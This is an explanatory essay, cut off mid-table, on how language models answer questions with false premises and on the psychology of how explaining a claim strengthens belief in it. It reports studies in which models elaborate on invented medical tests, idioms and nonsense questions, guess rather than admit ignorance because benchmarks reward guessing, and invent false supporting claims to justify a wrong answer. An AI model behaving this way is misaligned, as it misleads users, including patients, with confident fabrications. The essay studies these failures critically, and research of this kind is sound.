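A "why" question presupposes that something is true. "Why do goldfish forget everything after three seconds?" presupposes that they do, which is a popular myth. The reply "because their brains are small" is short for "goldfish forget everything after three seconds because their brains are small". A statement of the form "*Q* because *P*" can be true only if *Q* is true, so anyone who gives a reason endorses the claim without stating it. Replying "I don't know why" also leaves the claim unchallenged, so anyone who wants to avoid endorsing it has to reject the premise.

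Self-explanations raise this problem less often, because a model that gives an invented reason for choosing B usually did choose B.

### An invented proverb

In April 2025, people found that they could get Google to explain sayings they had just made up. When they searched for a saying followed by the word "meaning", the Gemini model that writes AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, interpreted it. Tangermann, in *You Can’t Lick a Badger Twice*, quotes the best-known example, in which the model explained that the badger "idiom" means you can't trick the same person twice.

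Google's interpretation is a sensible guess at what the phrase would mean if anybody used it, and a person might well guess the same. According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the mistake was assuming that the phrase was established. Google could have warned that no such saying seemed to exist and then offered the same interpretation. The examples that spread online were the failures, so they don't show how often the summaries went wrong.

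### A made-up blood test

Mahmud Omar and colleagues, working with the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, measured how often models accept false medical details. Physicians wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models. An answer failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, and passed if it expressed doubt or didn't mention it.

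According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), the models failed on 66% of cases on average. The worst, a distilled version of DeepSeek, failed on more than 80%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, failed on 53%. Lowering the models' temperature had almost no effect.

In a second round, described in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, the researchers added one line to the prompt reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. GPT-4o's failure rate fell to 23%. The average fell by a third, to 44%, though Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said the reminder cut errors "nearly in half".

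The reminder contained no medical facts, so GPT-4o must often have failed to doubt the invented detail even when it could have. However, answers that ignored the detail also passed, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o not mentioning the detail rather than recognizing it as invented. The reminder might also make the model doubt real tests, which could be checked by giving it the same reminder with cases in which every detail is genuine.

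The same group later tested models on bad advice about real conditions instead of invented terms. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, published in February 2026, describes a study in which they ran more than a million prompts through nine models. Some prompts contained real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, such as telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted that advice. Klang concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

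Such rates look more or less alarming depending on what the researchers count. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. In 45 questions, they planted something that does not exist, such as a fictitious bracket system listed among real ones. Of the models' 225 answers to those questions, 98 (44%) described a nonexistent appliance at length without hedging.

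Across all 500 answers, 89.8% contained something unsupported, most often a citation that Allaf and Ozcan could not verify. Only 13% contained an error they thought could change a patient's treatment. Individual models ranged from 73% to 100% on the first measure, but only from 10% to 16% on the second. The researchers defined the severity categories themselves, and a single hedge could keep an answer about a nonexistent treatment protocol out of the serious category.

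### Nonsense questions

BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, tests whether models object to questions that make no sense. Its second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. They use real terms in ways that look legitimate but aren't. Three language models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports how often models released up to early 2026 clearly pushed back.

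| Model | Company | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent version) | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 2% |

The high scores are recent. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025. Larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored far lower than Qwen 3.5 despite having far more parameters.

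Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three graders, a potential conflict of interest. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 of the benchmark's published answers, found little sign that this mattered. Claude graded Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two graders did, but the OpenAI grader gave OpenAI's models about a quarter of a point more than the others did, on a scale from 0 to 2.

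Orbis mainly complains that the benchmark gives no credit to a model that notices the nonsense and answers anyway. When asked about the "fiduciary intensity" of paragraphs in a board resolution, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that this "is not a standard legal term", then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three graders gave this answer zero. But only about 6% of the answers graded as acceptance showed such explicit recognition, so the complaint can account for only a small part of the failures. Orbis also accepts that there is a case for judging only what the user sees. A lawyer who used Gemini's scoring system, for example, would be measuring something that does not exist.

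### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably make models object more often to false premises. Arena found that switching on extended reasoning reduced clear pushback for most model families outside Anthropic. Orbis compared 25 pairs of results, each from one model at two reasoning levels. More reasoning helped in 8 pairs, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6.

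*AbstentionBench* supports this with a different comparison. It covers 20 sets of questions that a model should decline to answer as asked, including some with false premises. Models with reasoning training declined 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt (the instructions given before a conversation) made models decline more often but did not solve the problem.

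One of Orbis's examples shows how reasoning can make nonsense more convincing. With reasoning off, Gemini 3 Pro answered a nonsensical legal question by saying, "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning on, it called the question "magnificent" and built an answer from cognitive fluency theory, signalling theory and the psychology of litigation. All three graders gave the first answer full marks and the second none. A reader would find the second answer harder to dismiss because it attaches real theories to a meaningless quantity, though Orbis sees deeper understanding in it.

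Orbis attributes much of the harm from reasoning to the way the graders score long responses. The graders had instructions to mark a response down if its answer outweighed its pushback, and reasoning made responses by models from companies other than Anthropic about 155 characters longer on average. Longer responses tended to score worse, but the correlation was modest (−0.38). The cause could also run the other way, since a model that accepts a question has to write out an answer.

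### Finding the error when told to look

A model can object to a false claim only if it can tell that the claim is false. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by corrupting popular answers from a moderated science forum on Reddit. A language model either negated a statement or swapped a term, for example changing "your DNA" to "your RNA" in a sentence about copying errors in dividing cells. People then checked that each new answer was plausible and wrong. This produced 1,001 pairs of questions and corrupted answers.

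Nine models, all from 2024 or 2025, had to judge whether an answer contained an error. Guessing would be right half the time. Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 71% of the time and GPT-4o 67%. Llama 3.3 70B also scored 67%, but mainly by flagging most answers as wrong. It flagged 90% of the corrupted answers and, based on the paper's precision figure, about 55% of the sound ones.

Finding and fixing the error was harder. GPT-4o located a swapped term 47% of the time. Even when the researchers marked the swapped term, GPT-4o restored the original just 28% of the time, though the test accepted only the exact wording. When the nine models pointed to the wrong place, about 61% of their choices were unrelated in meaning to the real error. Six of the nine, including GPT-4o, became less accurate when shown the sound and corrupted answers side by side, which should have made the task easier.

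Asking for a chain of thought did not help much either. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 0.70 to 0.64 when the worked examples in its prompt included reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning cannot make up for missing knowledge. Newer models may know more, but the result shows that some failures to object come from missing knowledge rather than politeness.

### Why models elaborate instead of objecting

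Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect this kind of ignorance to what a model writes. They imagine using a model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The test consists half of valid statements and half of random errors. For a model fresh from its first stage of training, when it learns to imitate a large body of text, they prove that, roughly,

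rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes as a classifier.

The bound is approximate and assumes, among other things, that there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose that a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing earns *p* on average and admitting ignorance earns 0. Guessing can never lower the score. If each wrong answer cost *c* points, guessing would pay only when

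*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They want the most widely used benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know", because adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the overall incentive to guess in place. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should guess only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

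This explains guessing better than it explains accepting a false premise. A model that learned to answer "I don't know why goldfish forget" would avoid the penalty but still endorse the myth. Arena suggests a related cause, which is that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. If nearly every training question has an answer, a model gets little practice at rejecting questions.

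Deference to the user probably contributes too. In Wu's experiment on swapped preferences, most models abandoned their own choice when a user pressed them, and a false premise may exert similar but milder pressure. Orbis links Claude's high scores to Anthropic's published policy of training it to correct users' mistakes. Anthropic says the developers of Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax trained models on large numbers of conversations with Claude, but these models scored no better than unrelated ones. Copying Claude's answers apparently did not pass on its habit of objecting. However, this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of deference, because Anthropic's models may differ from others in many other ways.

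A more mechanical explanation is that a model may answer when a name is familiar, even if it lacks the relevant fact. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) cites work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found internal features in Gemma 2 that respond to known people and things and suppress refusals. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On their account, the model declines by default, and familiarity switches the refusal off. "Serum neurostatin" could trigger this because "serum", "neuro" and "statin" are all common in medical writing, but this is a guess.

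Kazei's own experiments, published in November 2026, suggest that the default may differ between models. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, seems to answer by default. Kazei asked it 784 factual questions. It answered 30% correctly, refused 19% and got 51% wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It never refused questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that the model refused in response to signs of a recent date, not because it was uncertain. He also found no distinct internal feature for confabulation. Confabulation looked like the model's ordinary attempt to answer when the fact was missing.

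Kazei could often predict a refusal from the model's internal state before the model wrote anything. These predictions were more accurate than the best prediction from the question alone, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage on these questions was too small to distinguish from chance variation.

Kazei then changed the model's internal state directly. Pushing it in one direction made Qwen begin nearly every wrong answer as a refusal, usually with the word "As", but only about a third of these answers ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal state, was just as effective at producing refusals. Pushing the state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations but left correct answers intact, so the signal seems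 to control whether the model attempts an answer, separately from the facts it has stored. Kazei's questions were about real events, though, and a model that refuses more often would not necessarily learn to point out a false premise.

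## Does explaining a claim make people believe it more?

People who explain how something might be true usually come to think it more likely. Psychologists call this the explanation effect, or explanation bias. Someone who answers "Why do goldfish forget everything after three seconds?" might therefore endorse the myth and also believe it more firmly afterwards.

Lee Ross and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a 1977 experiment, which Hirt and Markman (1995) describe in *Multiple Explanation*. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients. The researchers then asked them to explain why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme. Participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them think the patient was more likely to do such a thing.

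Because they knew this, they had no reason to infer from the question that the event had happened, and they learned nothing new about the patient by writing the explanation.

Researchers have since found the effect with elections, sporting events and theories about society. People who explained why they might succeed at an anagram task became more confident that they would. In some experiments, explaining an outcome also changed what people later did. In one experiment, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it. The people in these experiments produced their own explanations, but Tešić and Hahn note that receiving an explanation from someone else also tends to raise confidence.

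### The risk-taking firefighters

Hirt and Markman measured the effect with a question about firefighters. They gave 307 students the records of one highly successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one. Each record included four answers from a test of whether the firefighter preferred risky or cautious actions. Both firefighters gave two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the records showed no connection between taking risks and doing the job well.

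Some students then had to imagine that risk-takers make better firefighters and write down why this might be so. Others did the same for the claim that risk-takers make worse firefighters, or that risk-taking makes no difference. A control group did maths problems instead. All the students then gave their own opinion of the relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 for no relationship, and estimated the correlation.

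| What the students explained | Average opinion | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers might do worse | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| Why risk-taking might make no difference | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Why risk-takers might do better | 10.12 | 0.65 |

These students had all seen the same records, but writing down a few reasons either doubled the average estimate of the correlation or pushed it below zero.

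Explaining why risk-taking might make no difference, the claim that fitted the records, had almost no effect on what students believed. They leaned as much as the control group did towards thinking that risk-taking helps. Perhaps it is harder to think of vivid reasons why two things are unconnected.

The groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in their opinions. A student whose opinion had shifted would therefore not have felt the unusual certainty that might have been a warning sign.

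People can go on believing a claim they have explained after the evidence for it is discredited. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which Craig Anderson ran in 1982. After participants had written their explanations, Anderson told them that the data on the firefighters were fictional. They still tended to rate the relationship they had explained as stronger than people who had explained nothing did. This makes some sense, because a reason such as "firefighters must take risks to save lives" doesn't depend on the data, but the participants had looked for that reason only because the experimenter asked them to.

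### Why explaining has this effect

Koehler (1991) reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and proposed that people explain a hypothesis by temporarily assuming it is true and then assessing how well it can account for the evidence. While they hold the assumption, it affects how they frame the problem, how they evaluate the evidence and what other information they look for.

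A student who assumes that risk-takers make good firefighters, for example, may notice the successful firefighter's two risky answers and overlook the two cautious ones. Her assumption then seems to fit the answers well, and she does not check whether the opposite assumption would fit them equally well. After the task she can drop the assumption, but she may still have the impression that it fit the evidence well.

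If Koehler is right, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true should make them more confident in it, even if they don't write an explanation.

Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem likelier by creating causal connections. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) offered a simpler account based on the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event as more likely when it comes to mind more easily. Carroll suspected that picturing the event might be enough, and asked students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election. Hirt and Markman list this experiment among the demonstrations of the effect.

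The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict that arguments for the explained outcome will come to mind more easily afterwards. One way to separate them would be to show people new, ambiguous evidence while they are still working on the explanation. Koehler's account predicts that they will interpret it in favour of the hypothesis, which ease of recall alone gives no reason to expect.

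### Explaining an alternative

If explaining one possibility makes people believe it more by keeping them from considering others, explaining a second possibility should reduce the effect. Psychologists call this counter-explanation. In most early experiments, people explained an outcome and then its opposite, so nobody could tell whether the second explanation had to be about the opposite outcome.

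Hirt and Markman therefore asked some students to explain two of the three possible relationships, one after the other. They wanted to know whether explaining any alternative would counteract the effect of explaining the first claim, and whether students' beliefs would simply fall midway between the two claims. The last column of the table shows that midpoint, calculated from the averages of students who explained only one claim.

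| First explanation, then second | Average opinion | If students split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, then no difference | 8.24 | 6.99 |
| No difference, then worse | 8.46 | 6.99 |
| Better, then no difference | 8.38 | 9.11 |
| No difference, then better | 8.57 | 9.11 |
| Better, then worse | 8.69 | 8.00 |
| Worse, then better | 8.93 | 8.00 |

All six averages were close to the control group's 8.24, and none differed significantly from it. The order made no difference either. If students were averaging, those who explained "worse" and "no difference" should have ended up below the middle of the scale, but they ended up about where they would have been without explaining anything.

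Hirt and Markman think that giving a second explanation makes people realise the answer is less predictable than it seemed, so they start to consider other possibilities themselves. The reasons students gave for their final opinions support this. Those who had explained one relationship mentioned 1.29 possible relationships on average, while those who had explained two mentioned 1.58 and were as likely to mention one they had not explained as one they had. But the control group mentioned 1.55, so the second explanation seems to have restored the students' ordinary open-mindedness rather than increased it.

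Counter-explanation can undo the harm from explaining a claim, but it may not correct a mistaken belief that someone already held. The records supported an answer of 7, and the answers from every group that explained two relationships stayed well above that.

The instructions may also have contributed. Before writing the second explanation, students read that the relationship they had just explained was "obviously" not the only possible one. Students who explained only one relationship did maths problems instead and did not read this sentence. A fairer comparison would include a group that read the sentence but wrote no second explanation.

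Counter-explanation significantly reduced the bias in Anderson's experiment, but participants still preferred the relationship they had explained first. Anderson also asked people to explain both possibilities before they saw any data, and this worked about as well. In Hirt and Markman's third study, the effect of counter-explanation depended on whether people found the alternative plausible, so an implausible one may not help.

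Litchfield and Fan asked people to think of the possible answers themselves. Participants read about Mary, a district manager at a burger chain, who complained that her employees were lazy and stole food. All 100 of her stores had the same problem, so she had concluded that the store managers couldn't be at fault. Participants who gave several explanations were more willing to delay acting and look for more information. But having several good explanations could also make people feel that they needed no more data, even if they hadn't checked any of them.

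### Inventing an event

Psychologists have also studied people who have to invent something they know they didn't see. This differs from explaining a claim, but it is a severe test of whether producing a false account can make people believe it, since they know at the start that it is made up.

Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, showed adults a video and then interviewed them face to face. The interviewer forced them to make up answers to questions about things that had not happened in the video, which the researchers call forced confabulation. The interviewer confirmed some of these answers as correct and responded to others with just "O.K." The witness knows her answer is a guess, so it is not yet a confabulation in the usual sense, but it can become one if she later reports it sincerely.

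A week later, participants had false memories of events they had knowingly invented. They had more of these false memories, and were more confident in them, when the interviewer had confirmed their answers. One to two months later, participants whose answers had been confirmed were also more likely to bring up the invented events unprompted.

In these early experiments, people typically invented a single detail, such as what kind of hat someone wore. In a study published in 2008, witnesses had to invent entire events, involving people, places and actions they had never seen. They resisted vehemently. A week later, the researchers tested whether the witnesses recognised the invented events as something they had seen, and found few false memories. After eight weeks, however, the witnesses freely reported their inventions nearly 50% of the time. Some had correctly and publicly rejected the same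 inventions at the one-week test.

People who know a story is false, and even say so, may therefore still come to believe it later. One plausible reason is that people forget a story's source sooner than the story itself. But witnesses had to recognise events in the first test and report what they remembered in the second, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the passage of time.

These experiments measured memory for events, and what people made up did not have to explain anything. They show that people can come to believe their own fabrications, but not that giving reasons for a claim makes them believe it.

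### Defending a choice or opinion one never had

Choice-blindness experiments address that question more closely, because participants accept a false claim about what they chose or said and then explain why they chose or said it.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) measured how accepting a switched photograph affects later choices. Forty people did the face task and then chose again from the same pairs. They picked the same face again in 93.3% of the normal pairs but 56.6% of the switched ones. When they had not noticed the switch, they chose their original face 43.8% of the time.

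Spending longer looking at the rejected face was not enough to explain why people came to like it more. The researchers openly handed another group the face they had rejected and asked them to look at it for ten seconds. This group stuck with their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people who had received the rejected face through a trick and explained "choosing" it.

But the participants who changed their minds had both believed they chose the face and explained why. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the explanation.

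Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) did separate them in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, a study of political opinions. Participants read 12 policy proposals on a tablet, such as returning control of Swedish elementary schools to the state, and marked how far they agreed on a line from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went through four of their answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of the marks to the opposite side of the line, turning agreement into disagreement or the reverse.

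All participants read these proposals aloud and said where their mark was and what it meant. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also had to explain why they held the opinion the mark indicated. The experimenter did not argue or comment. Participants could correct any mark that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

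Participants who accepted an altered mark shifted their opinion towards the false answer, and more so if they had given reasons for that answer. Those who corrected the mark barely changed their opinion. The table combines two experiments with 372 participants in total.

| Participants who accepted the altered answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed it | About 20 points | About 10 points |
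| Also gave reasons for it | About 30 points | About 20 points |

The false feedback alone produced a substantial change, and giving reasons added about 10 points, with a likely range of 3 to 16. The extra shift was still there a week later, when much of the original effect had faded. Someone who had noticed the trick and was just playing along would have had little reason to repeat the false answer on paper by then.

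This is the most direct evidence that giving reasons strengthens a false belief about oneself, but it has a weakness. The researchers randomly assigned who gave reasons, but they could not randomly assign who accepted the altered answers. People who had to give reasons corrected more of the altered marks (53% against 44% in the first experiment, 56% against 46% in the second), so the two groups who accepted the marks may have contained different kinds of people. When the researchers compared all the altered trials, corrected or not, giving reasons added only about 3 points in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant.

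Asking for reasons may have led some people to notice that they couldn't defend the opinion and correct it, while leading others to find arguments for it and become more attached to it. These opposite effects would explain why the overall effect was so small, but the difference in correction rates was not statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for other factors.

The amount of explaining did not seem to matter among people who accepted the false answer. In the second experiment, they spoke for from 36 seconds to over four minutes, and those who spoke longer did not shift more. Among people who corrected the answer, those who took longer ended up slightly closer to the false position. Strandberg and colleagues noticed informally that these participants often began arguing for the false position before backtracking. They suggest that even a little such arguing can influence a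 person, but people who were less sure of their opinion might also have taken longer to correct the answer.

These participants were wrong about their own earlier answer. An opinion about who should run schools can't be false in the way that a claim about firefighters can. The experiment shows that defending a supposed opinion can help turn it into a real one, but not that defending a factual error makes people believe it more. Experiments such as Hirt and Markman's provide the evidence for that.

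### When explaining lowers confidence

Explaining can also make people less confident that they understand something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks, and then to explain in detail how the objects work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

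In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether asking people to explain policies would moderate their politics. They asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants then explained in writing how two of the policies worked and rated their understanding again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

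Participants' positions also became slightly more moderate after they explained how a policy worked. The researchers scored extremity as the distance from the middle of the scale, from 0 to 3. Among participants who gave their positions both before and after explaining, the score fell from 1.41 to 1.28. In a second experiment, other participants listed reasons for their position instead of explaining how the policy worked. Their positions did not become more moderate, and their sense of understanding fell less than it did among participants who explained.

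Fernbach and colleagues used this difference to reconcile their result with the explanation effect. People can give reasons by appealing to values, hearsay or general principles, which requires little knowledge. Explaining a mechanism forces them to confront what they don't know.

The political half of this finding has not replicated. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second and third experiments with much larger groups. Participants again felt that they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no less extreme. The replications did confirm that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it. FORRT, an open-science organisation that records replications, lists a second failed replication, by Walker and colleagues (2023). People in that study who had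 set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions, the opposite of the original result.

The part that did replicate concerns how well people think they understand something, not whether they believe it. Someone who fails to explain how a toilet flushes doesn't start to doubt that it flushes, and someone who finds she can't explain how a flat tax would work may still be sure that it would be good. So a drop in people's confidence that they understand something is poor evidence that explaining a false claim would make them give it up.

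### What determines the direction

The distinction between reasons and mechanisms doesn't fully account for when explaining raises belief. Hirt and Markman asked students how or why a relationship might be true, which invites a causal account, and the students' beliefs moved strongly towards the claim. But a causal account like "risk-takers save more lives" is easy to produce, unlike a working description of cap-and-trade.

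How easily people find an explanation may therefore matter more than its type. An explanation that comes easily makes the claim seem to fit what they know, while getting stuck shows them a gap in their knowledge. A finding from Fernbach and colleagues supports this. People asked to list reasons also lost a little confidence in their understanding, and the decline came mainly from those who could not think of any.

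Current evidence suggests that explaining a claim is most likely to make people believe it more when they consider only that claim, assume for the moment that it is true, and easily think of reasons to support it. Considering a plausible alternative can remove this effect. Having to explain in detail how something works makes people less confident that they understand it, but there is little evidence that it makes them believe the claim less.

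None of this depends on whether the claim is true. False claims can be easy to explain, such as the myth that goldfish forget quickly, which makes sense to anyone who thinks small brains have short memories. A researcher could test how ease of explanation affects belief by giving people false claims that are equally believable at first, some easy to explain and some hard. The researcher would measure belief in each claim separately from the feeling of understanding it.

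## Does explaining a false claim lead a model to further errors?

Explaining a false claim could lead a model to write more false statements in support of it, become more confident in it, or become harder to correct. Each of these effects needs its own evidence. A model might invent a whole career for a person it wrongly credited with an invention, yet drop the story when a user objects. It might also stick to a wrong answer that it has never tried to explain.

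All three could result from commitment, especially since models learn from text in which people usually follow an answer with support for it.

### Supporting a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, described models that made new false claims to justify an earlier one. They tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, both now long out of date. When they asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime, it said no and gave 13 × 745 = 9,677 as the reason. The product is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime. When they asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said that it is not.

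The researchers used 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 of each of three types. The first type asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. All the numbers were prime, and the right answer to every other question was no. A model could therefore justify a wrong answer only with a specific false claim, such as an invented factor or flight.

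GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9%. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", and when they were wrong, they always then justified the answer. Zhang and colleagues then started new conversations and asked each model about its own false supporting claims. GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%.

They argue that a transformer does too little computation before each token to work out whether a large number is prime, so a model that begins with "yes" or "no" is guessing. After "no", the natural continuation is a factor, and if the number is prime, any factor the model gives other than 1 and the number itself will be false.

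Zhang and colleagues tested what the models knew by asking only about false claims, so the right answer to a question about a factor was always no. GPT-4 had also said no to most of the original questions about primes, so a habit of saying no to such questions could explain both results. That habit can't explain the results on senators and flights, where GPT-4 usually said yes at first and then rejected its own supporting claim. Including some true claims would have shown how well the models could tell them from false ones.

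Telling the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors about senators and reduced them to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. This result fits the commitment account, but reasoning first also gave the models more computation before they had to answer. The models could still make mistakes partway through their reasoning. When GPT-4 reasoned first and still answered wrongly, about 95% of those answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

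The steering experiment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests the cause more directly, because the researchers chose the answer. In one puzzle, the golfer Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above Ada, and the question was whether Ada could have finished first. A small Qwen model correctly answered no. After the researchers steered it towards yes, it wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada had won. That conclusion follows from the false statement, which the model needed to reach the chosen answer.

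Steering can also damage a model's reasoning in general. Under much stronger steering, another small Qwen model wrote gibberish about something being a "choyevness" before giving the intended answer. The golf example is more convincing because the steering was mild and the error was exactly the one the answer required.

### Changing the first wrong fact

If a false claim causes later errors, replacing it with the truth should prevent some of them. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output* with 200 obscure factual questions and three models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. Of the 600 answers, 128 contained a wrong fact followed by at least one claim that built on it. The researchers excluded 17 in which the model hedged or refused, leaving 111.

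One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. The correct answer is Ichisuke Fujioka, but GPT-OSS-120B named a different engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had demonstrated the lamp. The researchers cut off the model's answer at the wrong name, put "Ichisuke Fujioka" in its place, and let the model continue. In a second version they used "Shoichi Tanaka", a plausible name that was also wrong. They did the same for the other answers. Two people who did not know which version they were reading then checked the claims that followed the name.

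With the correct fact inserted, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of false or unsupported later claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75, although the continuations were about as long as before. But inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both versions, 45.4% contained a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

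The researchers also asked each question again in a fresh conversation, and the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases. So for these questions, the models were almost never suppressing a correct answer they could have given.

This rules out one version of the commitment account, in which a model could answer correctly but is led into error by a bad start. Zhang and colleagues had instead tested whether a model could identify its supporting claims as false, which is possible even if it can't answer the original question. For example, GPT-4 could not tell that 9,677 was prime, but it could tell that 13 was not a factor. Sadi and colleagues did not ask GPT-OSS-120B separately about the engineer's employer or the city, so their results don't show whether it would have rejected those details.

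The two sets of questions also differ, because a model can check a proposed factor by calculation but can't work out where a little-known engineer gave a demonstration. Sadi and colleagues say their questions were the least favourable to the idea that models know better, and suggest repeating the experiment with questions each model can answer correctly on its own.

Even the remaining result, that changing the first fact removes about half of the later errors, may overstate the effect of commitment. The researchers selected the 111 answers because they already contained a chain of errors, so almost any change that made the model write a new continuation would probably have produced fewer errors, through regression to the mean. This would also explain why a second wrong name reduced errors as much as the right one. A better comparison would have the model continue several times from its own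 wrong fact, sampling tokens with some randomness. If those continuations nearly always contained errors, the original fact would be the cause.

Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the later errors may have been made up independently of the earlier ones. They also note that 72 of the 111 answers came from ALLaM-2-7B, the smallest of the three models. Their first set of questions, which they wrote themselves, produced at most one usable error, so they switched to harder ones. Chains of errors like these may therefore be common only when a model knows little about the subject.

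The result is still useful to anyone who corrects a model's draft. Nearly half of the corrected answers contained another error later on. In the answer about the arc lamp, for example, putting in the right name would not give the model the rest of Fujioka's biography.

### Do errors spread faster in larger models?

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that "bigger language models are less reliable" because their errors accumulate faster within a response. He had models from three families write biographies and other long factual answers without a chain of thought. A Claude model with web search then extracted each factual claim and marked whether the evidence supported it.

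Unsupported claims became more common towards the end of a response in almost every model. Chakrabarti reports that the relative rise was up to 39 times greater in larger models. In biographies by Qwen3 models, the rate of unsupported claims rose by 5.8% of its starting value for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 229.6% for the one with 32 billion.

The smaller model's rate of unsupported claims could barely rise, because it started at 90.1%. Even if every claim at the end had been unsupported, the relative rise would have been only 11%. The table shows the start rates and relative rises that Chakrabarti reports for biographies, along with figures derived from his results. The odds of an unsupported claim, *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability, give a fairer comparison between models that start at very different rates.

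| Qwen3 parameters | Unsupported at start | Unsupported at end | Relative rise | Rise in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 98.6% | 1.6% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
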